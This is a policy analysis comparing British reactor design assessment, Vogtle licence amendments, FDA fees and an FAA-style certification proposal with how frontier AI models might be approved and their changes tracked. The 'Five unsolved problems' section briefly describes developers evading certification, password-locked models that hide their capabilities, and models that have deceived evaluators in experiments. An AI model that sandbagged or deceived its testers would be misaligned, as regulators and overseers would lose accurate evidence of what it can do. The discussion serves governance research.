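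In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) later tested the finding on more drugs and more kinds of safety problem. They first checked whether deadlines changed when the FDA made its decisions. Urgent drugs, which had a six-month deadline, were about eight times as likely to be approved in month six as in month four. Before the 1992 law, there was no such increase in month six.

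They then examined 337 drugs, adjusting for how new each drug was, the disease it treated and the company's experience. Drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a new top-level warning and 6.9 times the odds of withdrawal for safety reasons.

Reviewers may have run out of time for the last stages, such as agreeing what the label should say. Carpenter and colleagues point out that missing the targets could have cost the FDA tens of millions of dollars in fees that paid for its staff. Once a deadline had passed, reviewers had much less reason to hurry. It is less likely that difficult drugs simply took longer to review and so tended to reach the deadline, because the comparison group included drugs that the FDA approved after the deadline, and those should then have been the most difficult of all.

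The two papers support the worry that attaching a deadline to the fee made some decisions worse, but they don't show that companies bought approvals. The fee system covered both groups of drugs, so comparing them doesn't measure the effect of paying. The 2012 sample also left out rejected drugs, so it can't show whether the FDA became more willing to approve them.

Even that may overstate the role of money. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that regulators around the world approve more drugs in December, at the end of each month and just before national holidays. Drugs approved at those times caused more serious harm to patients, including more hospital admissions and deaths. These dates carried no explicit quota or financial penalty, and regulators appear to rush because they want to finish pending work.

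This is relevant to the two-year target that ONR and its partners adopted in 2026. ONR recovers its costs even if an assessment runs late, so missing the target would not cut its income as it could have cut the FDA's. But its inspectors could still rush the last topics. An AI regulator would be wise to keep its income from depending on its speed, and to publish the dates of its decisions so outsiders could look for the same bunching.

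### Who pays to test AI models

Governments, donors and developers pay for AI evaluation. Taxpayers fund Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models by agreement with the companies that make them. Some independent evaluators rely on donations, while others charge the developer whose model they are testing. The last arrangement is most like GDA because the company pays, but it is quite different on the points that protect ONR's independence.

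| | British reactor assessment | American drug review under the 1992 law | AI evaluator hired by the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the fee | ONR, to cover its costs | Congress, after bargaining with the FDA and interest groups | The developer and evaluator, by contract |
| Who chooses the reviewers | ONR | The FDA | The developer |
| What the income depends on | Work done, whatever the result | Partly on meeting deadlines | The contract, and whether the developer wants to hire the evaluator again |
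| Who makes the final decision | ONR | The FDA | The developer |

Even a scrupulous evaluator in the last column knows that the developer can hire someone else next time and can release the model whatever the report says. A regulator could remove the first problem by collecting the fee and assigning the evaluator. The second would remain unless the law made release depend on the result.

An evaluator funded by public money or donations doesn't have to please a paying client, but it still depends on the developer for access to the model before release, perhaps with the safeguards switched off to test what the model would do without them. If the developer also supplies the computing power, decides how many days the tests may last and reviews the report before publication, it has a lot of influence even without paying a fee.

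### A hypothetical fee for a frontier model

Developers seldom publish what a training run costs. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal to certify frontier models much as the United States certifies aircraft, put the cost of training that year's most capable models at more than $100 million and projected $1 billion for a single model by 2027. The example below uses $1 billion as a rough figure for late 2026, but the projection is old and could be wrong by a wide margin.

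If a regulator charged a developer as much as ONR charged for the HPR1000, the most expensive of the four assessments, the developer would pay £41.9 million, or about $54 million at an assumed $1.30 to the pound.

| Hypothetical case | Fees | Share of training cost |
|---|---|---|
| One review of a model that cost $100 million to train | $54 million | 54% |
| One review of a model that cost $1 billion to train | $54 million | 5% |
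| Full reviews of four models released from one $1 billion training run | $218 million | 22% |

A large developer could afford a single review but might struggle to afford repeated ones, because it might owe the full fee again after a few months. The first row also shows how a charge of this size would favour the biggest companies. A regulator could reduce the burden by charging for the time it spends, as ONR does, and examining only what had changed since the last model, provided it could tell what a change had affected.

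A regulator would run short of staff before it ran short of money. If an AI review took the 29,000 working days that ONR spent on the AP1000, and had to be finished in three months, about 530 specialists would have to work full time on one model. Reviewing a model may take far less work than reviewing a power station, partly because the regulator would not have to consider earthquakes or spent fuel. But even a tenth of the effort would occupy more than 50 people for three months, and several companies might apply at once.

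Many of the people who could do this work already work for the developers, which can pay far more than a government. Fees would let a regulator raise salaries. It could also hire contractors, as ONR does, but many of them would have worked for the companies under review or hope to later. AI agents could do some of the testing and document reading, but the regulator would need to check their work, particularly if they ran on a model from the company it was reviewing.

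A bigger budget would not secure access for an AI evaluator either. ONR gets thousands of documents from a vendor because it can withhold its acceptance and, later, its permission to build. A developer that is free to release its model anyway has much less reason to hand over the weights, the training records or a version without safeguards, so even a well-funded evaluator may have to accept whatever access the developer offers.

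## Hinkley Point C and Vogtle: changes to an approved design

A regulator accepts one version of a design, and the builder keeps changing it. EDF says it made about 7,000 changes to the EPR for Hinkley Point C, its power station in Somerset, and most if not all seem to have come after British regulators accepted the design in 2012. At Vogtle in Georgia, where a utility has built two AP1000 reactors, the American regulator processed 195 requests to amend the licences. An AI developer would change its product far more often than either company, so a scheme for approving AI needs a way to decide which changes invalidate the approval.

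### What the vendor freezes

The design reference is the list of documents that defines the plant. In Step 1, ONR and the vendor agree how the vendor will manage it, and in Step 2 they freeze it at the design reference point. ONR requires the safety case to match the design reference exactly. Otherwise, its inspectors might approve calculations for a pump that the designers had already replaced.

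Besides the design reference, which defines the plant, the vendor keeps a master document submission list. This list identifies the evidence about the plant and records the latest version of everything the vendor has sent to the regulators. It changes throughout the assessment as the vendor answers questions and withdraws old documents, so ONR and the vendor agree a cut-off date for new material in each step.

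Before ONR issues its decision, the vendor updates the design reference and the safety case to include its answers and any agreed changes, and lists the promises it has not yet worked into the design. ONR's acceptance then refers to the updated safety case, the design reference and the list of promises. The vendor must also record the assumptions behind the safety case, such as how often the operator will maintain a piece of equipment, because a plant can match every drawing and still be unsafe if its operator doesn't know about those assumptions.

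The vendor can still change the design after the freeze, and may have to if ONR finds a fault. ONR expects the vendor to manage changes with a system like the one licensees use for plants under construction. The vendor sorts each proposed change by its potential effect on safety and security, a committee oversees the sorting, and the vendor alerts ONR to the more significant changes. ONR inspects how well this system works. If a significant change comes late in the assessment, ONR decides whether to accept it. If ONR accepts the change, it and the vendor set a new reference point.

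If a design changes after acceptance, ONR may reassess the parts affected, "including consequential effects in other areas". EDF found at Hinkley Point C that these effects can extend far beyond the original change.

### The 7,000 changes at Hinkley Point C

In January 2024 NNB GenCo, the EDF company building Hinkley Point C, announced that the station would cost more and take longer. The company explained in its newsletter that the design had been "substantially adapted to meet British regulations with 7,000 design changes", which required 35% more steel and 25% more concrete. Journalists repeated the figures, and some named ONR as the only cause, though NNB GenCo had not. ONR then reviewed its own influence on the design and published the results that October.

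ONR could not establish exactly what the 7,000 changes were. It believes about 5,000 date from the basic design phase, between 2014 and 2018, and that NNB GenCo specified another 2,000 at the detailed design stage in 2019. GDA produced only 82 changes. ONR had agreed 28 by the end of Step 4, and the other 54 came while the vendors were closing the GDA issues.

Most of the 7,000 changes were probably small. NNB GenCo sorts its changes into three types, and only 7% of those at the detailed stage, or about 140, were in the most significant type. That type also includes changes that were expensive or disruptive but unrelated to nuclear safety. ONR could not get a breakdown of the earlier 5,000. If the same share of those were in the most significant type, the project would have had about 490 such changes in all.

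ONR asked NNB GenCo which changes had affected the cost and schedule most, and reviewed seven groups:

| Group | Example of a change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| High integrity components | A short straight pipe in the main cooling circuit, which leaves fewer welds that inspectors cannot fully examine | If some parts fail, such as the reactor vessel, nothing can prevent a large release of radiation |
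| Safety classification | Higher standards for cooling the spent fuel pool | The vendors had put some systems in too low a class |
| Control systems | The backup without software | The two computer platforms could fail together |
| Heating and ventilation | Separate backup cooling | The vendors had not shown that the plant could cope if ventilation failed |
| Insulation | Metal in place of fibre around the main reactor components | Loose fibres could block the flow of emergency cooling water |
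| Concrete and steel | New and larger buildings | Mostly site conditions and the company's own choices, according to ONR |
| Smaller changes | Monitors that detect open fire doors | The vendors had relied on staff to keep the doors shut |

The ventilation work had the widest effects. NNB GenCo doubled the number of protection system cabinets from 18 to 36, and the extra cabinets gave off more heat and needed more cooling. The company also raised the ventilation to Class 1, so the ventilation needed its own Class 1 control system. Two of the four buildings that house the safety systems gained another floor. Each of these effects created a lot of work, but engineers could trace them because they can calculate how much heat a cabinet gives off and how much room a fan needs.

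Replacing the fibre insulation with metal also required other design changes and new tests. Metal insulation takes up more space, so NNB GenCo had to rearrange equipment. It redesigned the filters that keep debris out of the cooling water and retested the pumps, because the results from Flamanville, the French plant on which it had based the design, no longer applied. NNB GenCo described this work as a recovery project lasting several years. It did not submit the formal design change to ONR until 2020.

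### Whether regulation caused the extra work

ONR concluded that the changes it reviewed were proportionate and that EDF and Areva had proposed or discussed all of them during GDA. In some cases, regulators elsewhere had asked for similar improvements, and EDF has since adopted metal insulation for its next French design, the EPR2. British law allows a company to refuse a safety improvement if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, but EDF and Areva never made that argument, even when the work was harder than they had estimated.

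ONR also disputes how much of the extra concrete it caused. NNB GenCo told it that the main civil works contract, which excludes marine works, needed about 21% more concrete than the earliest available estimate, from 2010. ONR estimates that changes agreed during GDA added less than 5% to the concrete and steel. It attributes much of the rest of the increase to ground conditions, buildings the site needed, lessons from other EPRs and extra protection after Fukushima.

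But parts of ONR's review support EDF. ONR's standard for high integrity components is specific to Britain, and ONR expects the spent fuel pool to have a safety case as thorough as the reactor's. "British regulations" also covers more than ONR's rules, including requirements from the Environment Agency and the Health and Safety Executive. So ONR could be right that it caused few of the changes, and EDF could also be right that British rules caused many.

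ONR's claim that GDA identified the changes early is only partly convincing. The assessment did identify the problems with ventilation and insulation, but NNB GenCo did not set up a team to solve the first until 2015 and did not submit its answer to the second until 2020. A company can know about a problem in 2012 without knowing what the solution will cost. ONR was also judging its own decisions, using a sample that NNB GenCo had selected based on impact on cost and schedule. Without a breakdown of the 7,000 changes, outsiders cannot tell what share regulation caused.

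Besides these changes, the licensee inherited about 700 assessment findings from GDA. ONR's *Hinkley Point C* (2022) records that 328 were still open in August 2022, nearly ten years after the design was accepted. ONR warned against treating that number as a measure of how finished the design was. ONR ties each finding to a milestone, such as loading the fuel, by which the licensee must resolve it.

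### A design written into law

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates reactors in the United States, certifies a design by making a rule. Westinghouse applied for certification of the AP1000 in March 2002, according to NRC (2006), and received it four years later. Anyone who builds the certified design must comply with the rule, and the NRC can demand different features only through set procedures. A company applying for a licence can therefore cite the rule instead of proving again that the design is safe.

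The AP1000 rule, in FindLaw's copy, divides the design document into tiers, which determine what a licensee must do before changing something:

| Tier | What it contains | How a licensee can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | The certified part: main design descriptions, limits on the site, and the tests that the finished plant must pass | It needs an exemption, which the NRC refuses if the change would significantly reduce safety |
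| Tier 2* | Details marked with an asterisk, such as fire areas and requirements for the fuel | It needs a licence amendment, although some items lose their asterisk once the plant has reached full power |
| Tier 2 | Supporting detail that the NRC has approved but not certified | It can usually make the change itself after checking the effect on safety |

Even for a Tier 2 change, the licensee must normally apply for an amendment if, for example, the change would cause "more than a minimal increase" in the likelihood or consequences of an accident that the NRC has already considered. The same applies if the change could cause a new type of accident or departs from the method of analysis behind the original safety case.

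Britain and the United States therefore decide differently which changes the regulator sees. A British vendor or licensee judges each change by its effect. An American licensee does the same for most of Tier 2, but for Tier 1 and the items with an asterisk, whether the NRC sees a change depends on where the detail appears in a document it approved years earlier. Going by location is more predictable, but it can protect a trivial detail as strongly as an important one.

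### 195 requests at Vogtle

By 9 August 2023 the NRC had completed 195 requests for licence amendments for Vogtle's two new reactors, and 104 of them also needed an exemption from Tier 1. Nist and Lopez-Santiago (2024) acknowledge in *10 CFR Part 52 Construction Lessons-Learned Report* that some requests had little or no bearing on safety. One kind was for edits to a bibliography, which needed the NRC's approval because the whole document containing it had an asterisk. In response to a 2017 request, the NRC allowed the licensee to use a set of criteria to decide which Tier 2* changes needed approval.

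The 195 requests include only changes that needed a licence amendment, whereas EDF's 7,000 seem to include even small corrections in documents. The two figures therefore do not show that Vogtle changed less than Hinkley Point C.

The NRC licensed the Vogtle reactors in February 2012. In March it found that a contractor's layout for the steel in the foundation of Unit 3 did not match the certified design. Workers could not resume installing the steel until early August, according to World Nuclear News' *Vogtle making good progress despite delay*. The builder also needed the NRC's permission to use stronger concrete. World Nuclear News' *Southern and SCE&G seek concrete answers* reports that the NRC amended the licence that October to allow concrete rated at 5,000 pounds per square inch instead of 4,000.

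The buildings around an AP1000 have gaps between them so that they do not collide in an earthquake. The NRC (2018) had already relaxed the requirements for these gaps once. In February 2020 Southern Nuclear, the licensee, reported that part of Wall 11 at Unit 3 was too close to the building next to it. According to a document in the NRC's hearing file, the company asked to reduce the minimum gap there from 3 inches to 2 1/16 inches. Its analysis showed that at least 1.32 inches would remain during the strongest earthquake in the plant's safety case, and the licence required more than 1 inch.

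The Blue Ridge Environmental Defense League, a campaign group, thought the NRC was looking at only part of the problem. Its *Petition for Leave to Intervene and Request for Hearing* (2020) argued that the gap had narrowed because the foundation had sunk and distorted. The group wanted construction to stop while engineers examined the whole group of buildings around the reactor. Southern Nuclear blamed a local construction error, and its own settlement study supported that explanation. The campaigners could not check the study's calculations because the company had shown the figures only to NRC staff.

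The NRC's *Southern Nuclear Operating Company, Inc.; Vogtle Electric Generating Plant, Unit 3* (2021) records that the staff approved the change on 4 August 2020, about six months after the request. A licensing board rejected a request for a hearing six days later, and the commissioners upheld that decision in December. The change was tiny, but the hard question was whether it reflected a local defect or something wrong with the foundation, which no system of tiers can determine.

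### How much the amendments delayed Vogtle

The NRC's average review time for Vogtle amendments rose from 164 days in 2013 to 250 in 2016. In 2017 managers set a goal of completing 90% of reviews within 180 days. Reviews became faster, but only 63% of all Vogtle reviews were completed within that time. The NRC can approve amendments much faster in an emergency. In January 2023 Southern Nuclear found that a pipe at Unit 3 vibrated too much, and it needed an amendment to repair the pipe without first changing the plant's operating mode. The NRC approved the amendment within days, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *What the Nuclear Regulatory Commission Got Right at Vogtle 3*.

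The NRC also created a process that let the licensee start work on a change before the NRC had finished reviewing it. The licensee could ask whether the NRC objected and, if the NRC did not, go ahead at its own risk. If the NRC later refused the amendment, the licensee had to restore the plant to its approved state.

Nist and Lopez-Santiago conclude that the NRC did not delay construction unnecessarily, because it usually decided by the date the licensee had requested. Both managed the NRC's oversight of the project, so they were judging their own work, as ONR was at Hinkley Point C. Southern Nuclear and the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, still wanted a quicker process for changes that hardly affected safety.

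The builders caused many of the changes at Vogtle. Nuclear Engineering International puts the final cost at about $36.8 billion, against an original estimate of $14 billion, and notes that work started before the design was complete. Factory-built sections arrived unfinished or in the wrong size. The National Academies' *Laying the Foundation for New and Advanced Nuclear Reactors* (2023) attributes part of the delay to major changes needed during construction, and warns that certification tends to freeze a design too early. It suggests that a vendor could build a demonstration plant under an older, two-stage licence and correct the design before having it certified.

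Similarly, Westinghouse has since applied to the NRC to update the AP1000's certified design to match Vogtle as built, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

### A frozen reference for an AI product

In a hypothetical case, a developer sells online shops an AI assistant that answers customers' questions and looks up their orders. A regulator has approved the complete product, so the frozen reference has to cover more than the model:

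| Part | What the developer records |
|---|---|
| Weights | A cryptographic fingerprint of the file, and the version of the software that runs it |
| System instructions | The full text |
| Tools | Permission to read the shop's order records, but not to change them, send email or make payments |
| Safeguards | The version and settings of each filter, the limits on access and the monitoring arrangements |
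| Permitted uses | Customer service for registered shops, in English and French |
| Evaluation results | The tests, the grading method and the scores, with a note of the exact version tested |

A cryptographic fingerprint is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing even one of the model's weights produces a completely different string, and nobody has a practical way to make another file with the same fingerprint. An inspector could not tell from the fingerprint how much the model had changed, because the string looks as different after a trivial edit as after months of retraining.

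The evaluation results are part of the safety case, so they have to match the rest of the reference. If the developer tested the assistant in March and rewrote its system instructions in April, the March results would be for a version no longer in use.

### Sorting four changes

The developer now wants to make four changes. It might sort them like this:

| Proposed change | Class | What the developer must do |
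|---|---|---|
| Correct the returns address in the system instructions | Minor | Record the change |
| Let the assistant issue refunds | Major | Get approval first |
| Retrain a filter to stop a newly discovered attack | Urgent | Tell the regulator at once and submit full tests afterwards |
| Train the model briefly to give shorter answers | Major until tests show otherwise | Repeat the safety tests and get approval |

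Adding the refund tool is the easiest change to classify. It leaves the weights untouched, so the fingerprint still matches, but the assistant can now pay out money. An AP1000 licensee would need a license amendment for a comparable change because it would make a new type of accident possible.

Correcting the address is a minor edit because it has little effect. An edit of the same length could change "never reveal a customer's address" to "rarely reveal a customer's address", and a rule based on the number of words altered would treat the two alike. The developer could protect some sentences and leave others free, much as the NRC does with its tiers, but it would have to choose them carefully. If it protected the whole text, it would need approval to correct an address, just as Vogtle's licensee needed approval to edit a bibliography.

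The filter is a harder case, because waiting for approval leaves customers exposed to a known attack, but the new version may miss things that the old one caught. Suppose the old filter missed five of 5,000 test requests. If the new one is twice as likely to miss a request, it will miss ten on average, but it has about a one in 15 chance of missing five or fewer, so the developer could mistake it for an equally good filter. A test set ten times as large would almost certainly reveal the difference, but it would take longer to run while the attack continued.

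The same weights in a model contribute to many kinds of behaviour, including its writing style and its caution. Training the model to give shorter answers might therefore also teach the assistant to leave out warnings or to stop checking an order before replying, even though it may alter each weight only slightly. At Hinkley Point C, engineers could trace a change from the cabinets to the ventilation and then to the extra floor. Nobody has a comparable drawing of a large model, so the developer has to test widely, including for behaviour that it never meant to change.

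This also limits what an AI regulator could copy from the American tiers. The NRC can protect the dimensions of a wall and leave the details of a staircase to the licensee, but an AI regulator cannot yet identify which weights matter for safety and let the developer change the rest. It would have to protect all the weights and review every round of training, unless it had approved that kind of change in advance.

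Small changes can also add up. If 20 updates each raised a filter's miss rate by 5%, the final rate would be about 2.7 times the original, although each step would probably be too small to show up in tests. The developer should therefore compare every new version with the one the regulator approved, as well as with the previous one.

The developer would sort the changes, as reactor vendors and licensees do, and would have a commercial reason to call a change minor. A regulator could inspect the developer's records and re-examine a random sample of the changes the developer had not submitted for approval. The regulator could also let the developer make some changes before the review was complete, provided the developer could reverse them, as the NRC did at Vogtle. A company that runs a model on its own servers and has kept a copy of the approved version can switch back to it far more easily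 than a builder can move a wall. But the company could not reverse a refund that the assistant had already paid, or recall weights that it had published.

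## A proposal to certify frontier models as aircraft designs are certified

Under approval regulation, a company may not sell a product, or sometimes even develop it, until a regulator has accepted test evidence that it is safe. The United States regulates new medicines and aircraft designs this way. *Certified Safe* is a detailed plan for regulating frontier models the same way, based mainly on the procedures of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

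In the FAA's type certification process, a manufacturer proposes a design and agrees with the agency on which tests will show that it is airworthy. It then builds prototypes and tests them on the ground and in the air. If the FAA accepts the results, the manufacturer may produce aircraft to that design. An AI regulator would also need something to test, so in this respect aircraft certification suits AI better than GDA does.

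The proposal praises the FAA's record, which as of 2024 was two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010. That count excludes the 346 people who died when two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019. The FAA had certified the aircraft, and during certification Boeing had hidden what it knew about an unsafe system.

### From training plan to release

Suppose a developer wants to train a model and offer it to the public through an app and to businesses through an API. Under the proposal in *Certified Safe*, the developer would first report how much computation the training will take. The process covers models whose pretraining and later training together need more than 10²⁶ (a hundred trillion trillion) arithmetic operations, a level no model had reached in 2024. The regulator, a hypothetical Federal AI Administration, could also include a smaller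 project with an unusual design.

The developer then applies for a training authorisation. In the application, it describes the model, its training data and the planned release, and shows that its data centres are secure enough. It also forecasts how capable the model will be at several points during training, with a margin of error for each. A board of independent experts and agency officials checks these forecasts, because they determine how much protection the developer needs before training starts. The developer may have to stop training partway through if its forecasts are too low, and pays for unnecessary security if they are too high.

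During training, the developer tests saved copies of the model against the forecasts. If it predicted that the half-trained model would solve between 30% and 50% of a set of hard programming tasks, and the model solves 65%, the developer would have to revise its later forecasts and perhaps tighten security. The board could halt training if it would not have authorised a model with the revised forecasts. The proposal gives the example of a model that is already as good as any in the world a third of the way through training.

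While training continues, the regulator draws up a certification basis, a list of the requirements the model must meet before release. The FAA's requirements for aircraft are exact. Emergency lights, for instance, must work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. The agency adds special conditions for unusual features, and it set 32 for the Airbus A380. If an AI model turned out to be able to browse the web by itself, the regulator might add a special condition, such as obeying the files that list pages automated visitors should avoid. The developer writes a plan for showing that the model meets each requirement.

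After training, the developer carries out the plan, trying to bring out the model's worst behaviour with whatever techniques future users will have. The regulator has full access to the weights. It repeats a sample of the tests, preferably without revealing which ones, and can add its own. If the model fails a requirement, the developer can retrain it and repeat many of the tests, or ask to release the same model under narrower conditions.

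A model that passes receives a deployment card, which states the conditions under which the developer may release it. Any other deployment is illegal. The developer must keep testing the model as new tools make it more capable, report incidents, allow inspections, and tell the regulator before retraining it to fix a fault. The certificate has no fixed expiry date, but the regulator can suspend or revoke it.

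### Where the proposal differs from GDA

| Stage | Proposal for AI | GDA |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Compulsory above the computing threshold | Voluntary, at the vendor's request and with a minister's agreement |
| Before the product exists | The developer needs permission to train | The regulators assess the design, and the operator needs permission to build it later, under its site licence |
| Standard | A list of requirements for each model | General principles, under which the vendor argues that risks are as low as reasonably practicable |
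| Checking | The developer tests the model and the regulator repeats some of the tests | ONR samples the safety case and may commission its own analysis |
| Result | A deployment card with legal force | A DAC without legal force |
| Afterwards | Retesting, incident reports and inspections | The DAC lasts up to ten years, and the site licence governs the plant |

The proposed AI process would combine a design review with parts of a nuclear site licence. A reactor vendor can leave GDA and still hope to sell its design to a company that applies directly for a licence, but a developer above the threshold would have no legal way to train or release its model in the United States outside the process. This would give the regulator the power to demand documents and access, which evaluators who depend on developers' agreement lack.

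The training authorisation has no counterpart in GDA. It is more like one of ONR's hold points, except that it comes earlier.

The two systems also set standards differently. The FAA specifies what a manufacturer must achieve, often with a number, while British regulators rely more on the company's argument that its design is safe. *Certified Safe* concedes that very specific requirements could miss something important and create an "illusion of safety assurance", and suggests relying more on broad principles while regulators still understand models poorly. The first AI certifications would then look more like British reactor assessments than American aircraft certifications, and developers would lose some of the predictability that makes the FAA's system attractive.

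### Licences to develop and licences to deploy

The idea of regulating training as well as release is older than this proposal. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a licence to deploy a model widely from a licence to develop one. Its 24 contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

A deployment licence works like the approval of a medicine, which a company may sell only after proper testing. Anderljung and colleagues doubt that such a licence would be enough for a model capable of large-scale harm. Someone could steal or leak the model before release. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access, and within a week people had posted them on several websites. Developers also use models internally and have paid testers try them, so there is no clear line between development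 and deployment. Some models may never be sold to the public because the company uses them to create other products.

A development licence could require a company to protect its weights, keep a register of incidents and assess the risks before each training run. Governments already regulate some research this closely. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate and fly under restrictions, and American laboratories that hold certain dangerous germs and toxins must register with the government and accept inspections.

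Anderljung and colleagues support licensing only for the most dangerous AI work and thought it might be excessive for the models of 2023. They warn that premature rules could write a poor understanding of the technology into law, burden safety research and favour established companies. *Certified Safe* partly addresses this concern by allowing a regulator to start with approval before release and add training authorisation once thieves have more reason to steal a model. But until it added training authorisation, the regulator would have no control over internal use.

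A US regime of this kind would also have to withstand legal challenges. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examine how approval might work in the United States, using the FAA, the FDA and the NRC as models. They borrow the NRC's separate permissions to build and to operate, and its requirement for features that prevent accidents. For AI, these features would include keeping a model on computers with no outside connection and stopping anyone from copying its weights out.

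Mark and Scher think the First Amendment's protection of free speech probably covers a model's algorithms and the text that people produce with it, but not its weights. Even where it applies, they expect courts to allow approval regulation as an "administrative prior restraint", a licensing system that restricts speech in advance but gives applicants procedural safeguards. Congress would have to pass a new law first. They worry most that the procedures agencies must follow when writing rules may be too slow for AI. This is a particular problem for a certification basis. The FAA keeps its standard requirements in federal regulations, but *Certified Safe* reports that most tests of frontier models become too easy to be useful within a few years. If a regulator wrote those tests into a regulation, it might still be enforcing them long after every model could pass.

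The idea lost support in Washington in 2025. The proposal took its computing threshold from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the Senate in 2023 that his company supported risk assessments before deployment as part of licensing. But in May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead. Meanwhile, developers have trained models above the threshold, so the process would now apply to existing models as well as future ones.

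### Five unsolved problems

*Certified Safe* discusses 13 challenges and rates five of them "deep", meaning that they need much more work if approval regulation is to succeed.

A developer could evade certification by deploying a model secretly. It could win approval for one model and run another, or copy a newly trained model and use it internally without permission. It could also disguise what a model can do. Researchers have shown this is possible by training a model to imitate a weaker one until someone enters a password. Volkswagen did something similar with 11 million diesel vehicles, whose software reduced emissions only during laboratory tests. Regulators found out when an employee ignored instructions and told them.

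The proposal would protect whistleblowers, develop ways of checking training through the hardware, and rely on developers' need for the regulator's goodwill when they next seek approval. This need for goodwill should be a good incentive in ordinary times, but it would be weakest when a company believed its new model was worth more than all its future approvals. According to the proposal, secret use would be most tempting when very valuable AI seems close.

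Writing the certification basis is harder still, because each requirement addresses a threat that somebody has already thought of. The FAA, for example, requires a way for a flight attendant to enter the cockpit in case both pilots collapse. It has had decades of accidents to learn from. An AI regulator would have few, and the worst harms might be unlike anything seen before or might come from several small faults acting together. The proposed remedies of special conditions, public consultation and more research would add to the list of requirements but wouldn't show that it was complete.

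Even with a complete list, the developer would need reliable tests, and *Certified Safe* points to the large amount of research on them. Better tests would help, but small errors add up over a long list. If a certification basis had 100 requirements, and each test wrongly failed a safe model 1% of the time, a safe model would have about a 37% chance of passing them all, assuming the errors were independent. The regulator would have to allow retests, which would also give an unsafe model more chances to pass. Some models have deceived their evaluators in experiments, and repeating the same test might not expose the deception.

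The computing threshold also becomes less useful every year. The computation needed for a given level of performance has been halving about every eight months, and the computing power a dollar buys has been doubling about every two years. If both trends continued for four years, they would cut training costs by factors of 64 and 4, or 256 together. A model that cost $150 million to train in 2024 would cost about $600,000 in 2028, in line with a forecast of roughly $1 million that the proposal cites. A fixed threshold would miss dangerous models that needed less computation, and it would cover many more developers as computing got cheaper.

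*Certified Safe* suggests several thresholds, with lighter duties at the lower ones, and would let the regulator change them. This would make the workload manageable, but training computation would still be a rough guide to danger. Anderljung and colleagues point out that users can make a finished model more capable, without adding to its training computation, by giving it tools or prompting it better.

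Delay is the remaining problem, because the proposal's supporters also want the United States to stay ahead in AI. The regulator would save time by planning the tests during training, and would get faster with practice. But the drug regulator took from 1980 to 2022 to cut its median review time from 32.5 months to 11, partly through the fees and deadlines that may have led to worse decisions. Eleven months would still be too long for a developer that might replace its model sooner.

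### Whole plant or component

*Certified Safe* proposes regulating "precisely the model itself" and leaving out the products that other companies build with it. ONR would be wary of this scope, since it won't assess a control system apart from its plant or accept a partial design that depends on supporting systems the vendor has left out. A general-purpose model may likewise depend on filters, instructions and staff that its developer has never seen.

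But a model is more dangerous by itself than a control system is, a point the proposal makes against people who want to regulate only the applications. Someone who stole a model's weights could start using all its abilities, whereas a control system stolen from a warehouse would just be some electronics. A regulator can therefore judge whether the weights are secure without knowing who the customers will be. But to judge whether an assistant gives patients safe advice, the regulator would need to know what the assistant can see, what it can do and who checks its answers.

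The FAA certifies engines and propellers as well as complete aircraft, so a manufacturer can offer one certified engine for several types of aeroplane. Each type still needs its own certificate with the engine installed. The AI proposal would certify the model, which corresponds to the engine, but not the systems built on it. A second approval for the most dangerous uses would fill this gap but would give the regulator more work.

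The deployment card is meant to supply some of the missing context, much as the generic site envelope does for a reactor. A vendor doesn't have to know where its reactor will be built, and ONR prefers an envelope wide enough to cover the likely sites. If the vendor instead uses the conditions at one real site, ONR has to reassess whether its conclusions apply to other sites.

An envelope works because physical conditions can mostly be ranked by severity. A building that survives a strong earthquake will normally survive a weaker one, so engineers can concentrate on the extremes. The uses of a general-purpose model can't be ranked this way. Testing a model as a maths tutor reveals little about how it would behave as a payroll clerk, and neither job is a more extreme version of the other.

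A card could limit conditions that can be ranked by severity, such as how long the model may work without a person checking it, how much money it may spend and how many copies may work together. If the developer tested the model at those limits, the regulator would have some reason to trust it in milder conditions. It would have less reason than it has to trust a reactor designed for a strong earthquake to withstand a weaker one, because models can fail on easy tasks after succeeding at hard ones. A developer that runs the model on its own servers could enforce many of these limits.

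The user's purpose is much harder to limit. Anderljung and colleagues give the example of copywriting, which is useful when a company writes to its staff and harmful when a propagandist spreads disinformation. The model might produce similar text for both, and its developer might not be able to tell the two uses apart. A card could forbid propaganda, but the company could enforce the ban only as it enforces its other terms of use, by punishing the people it catches. A reactor's safety case also relies on assumptions about its operator. But the operator is licensed and inspected and takes on those assumptions with the design, whereas almost anyone can open an account with an AI service.

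A card could define an online shop's assistant almost as fully as a design reference defines a reactor, because the developer controls its instructions and the shop gives it one narrow job. For a general API, the card could specify the tools and the level of access but not most of the uses. Once a developer published the weights, users could ignore any limit that wasn't built into the model and try to remove the rest by retraining it. *Certified Safe* therefore matches the tests to the type of release, so a model with published weights would have to remain safe after testers had retrained it. Until developers can build safeguards that survive retraining, such a model could pass only if it was harmless without safeguards.

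### Deliberate misuse

ONR treats security separately from safety because an attacker, unlike an earthquake, looks for the weakest point. The as-low-as-reasonably-practicable test compares the cost of a further precaution with the risk it removes. ONR does not quantify attackers' actions, so it applies the test to accidents but not to attacks. For security, the government defines the threat. The vendor identifies what someone could steal or sabotage, which determines how strong the protection must be, and gives evidence that the design can provide that protection.

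*Certified Safe* takes a similar approach to theft. It would rate each data centre by the attackers it could keep out, from people making a moderate effort to foreign states. Misuse by customers would instead be one of many subjects in the certification basis. The proposal accepts that regulators may be unable to calculate such risks, and mentions the alternative of reducing them as low as reasonably practicable. But ONR reserves that test for accidents. If attackers change their methods after every new precaution, nobody can say how much risk the precaution removed or whether it was worth the money.

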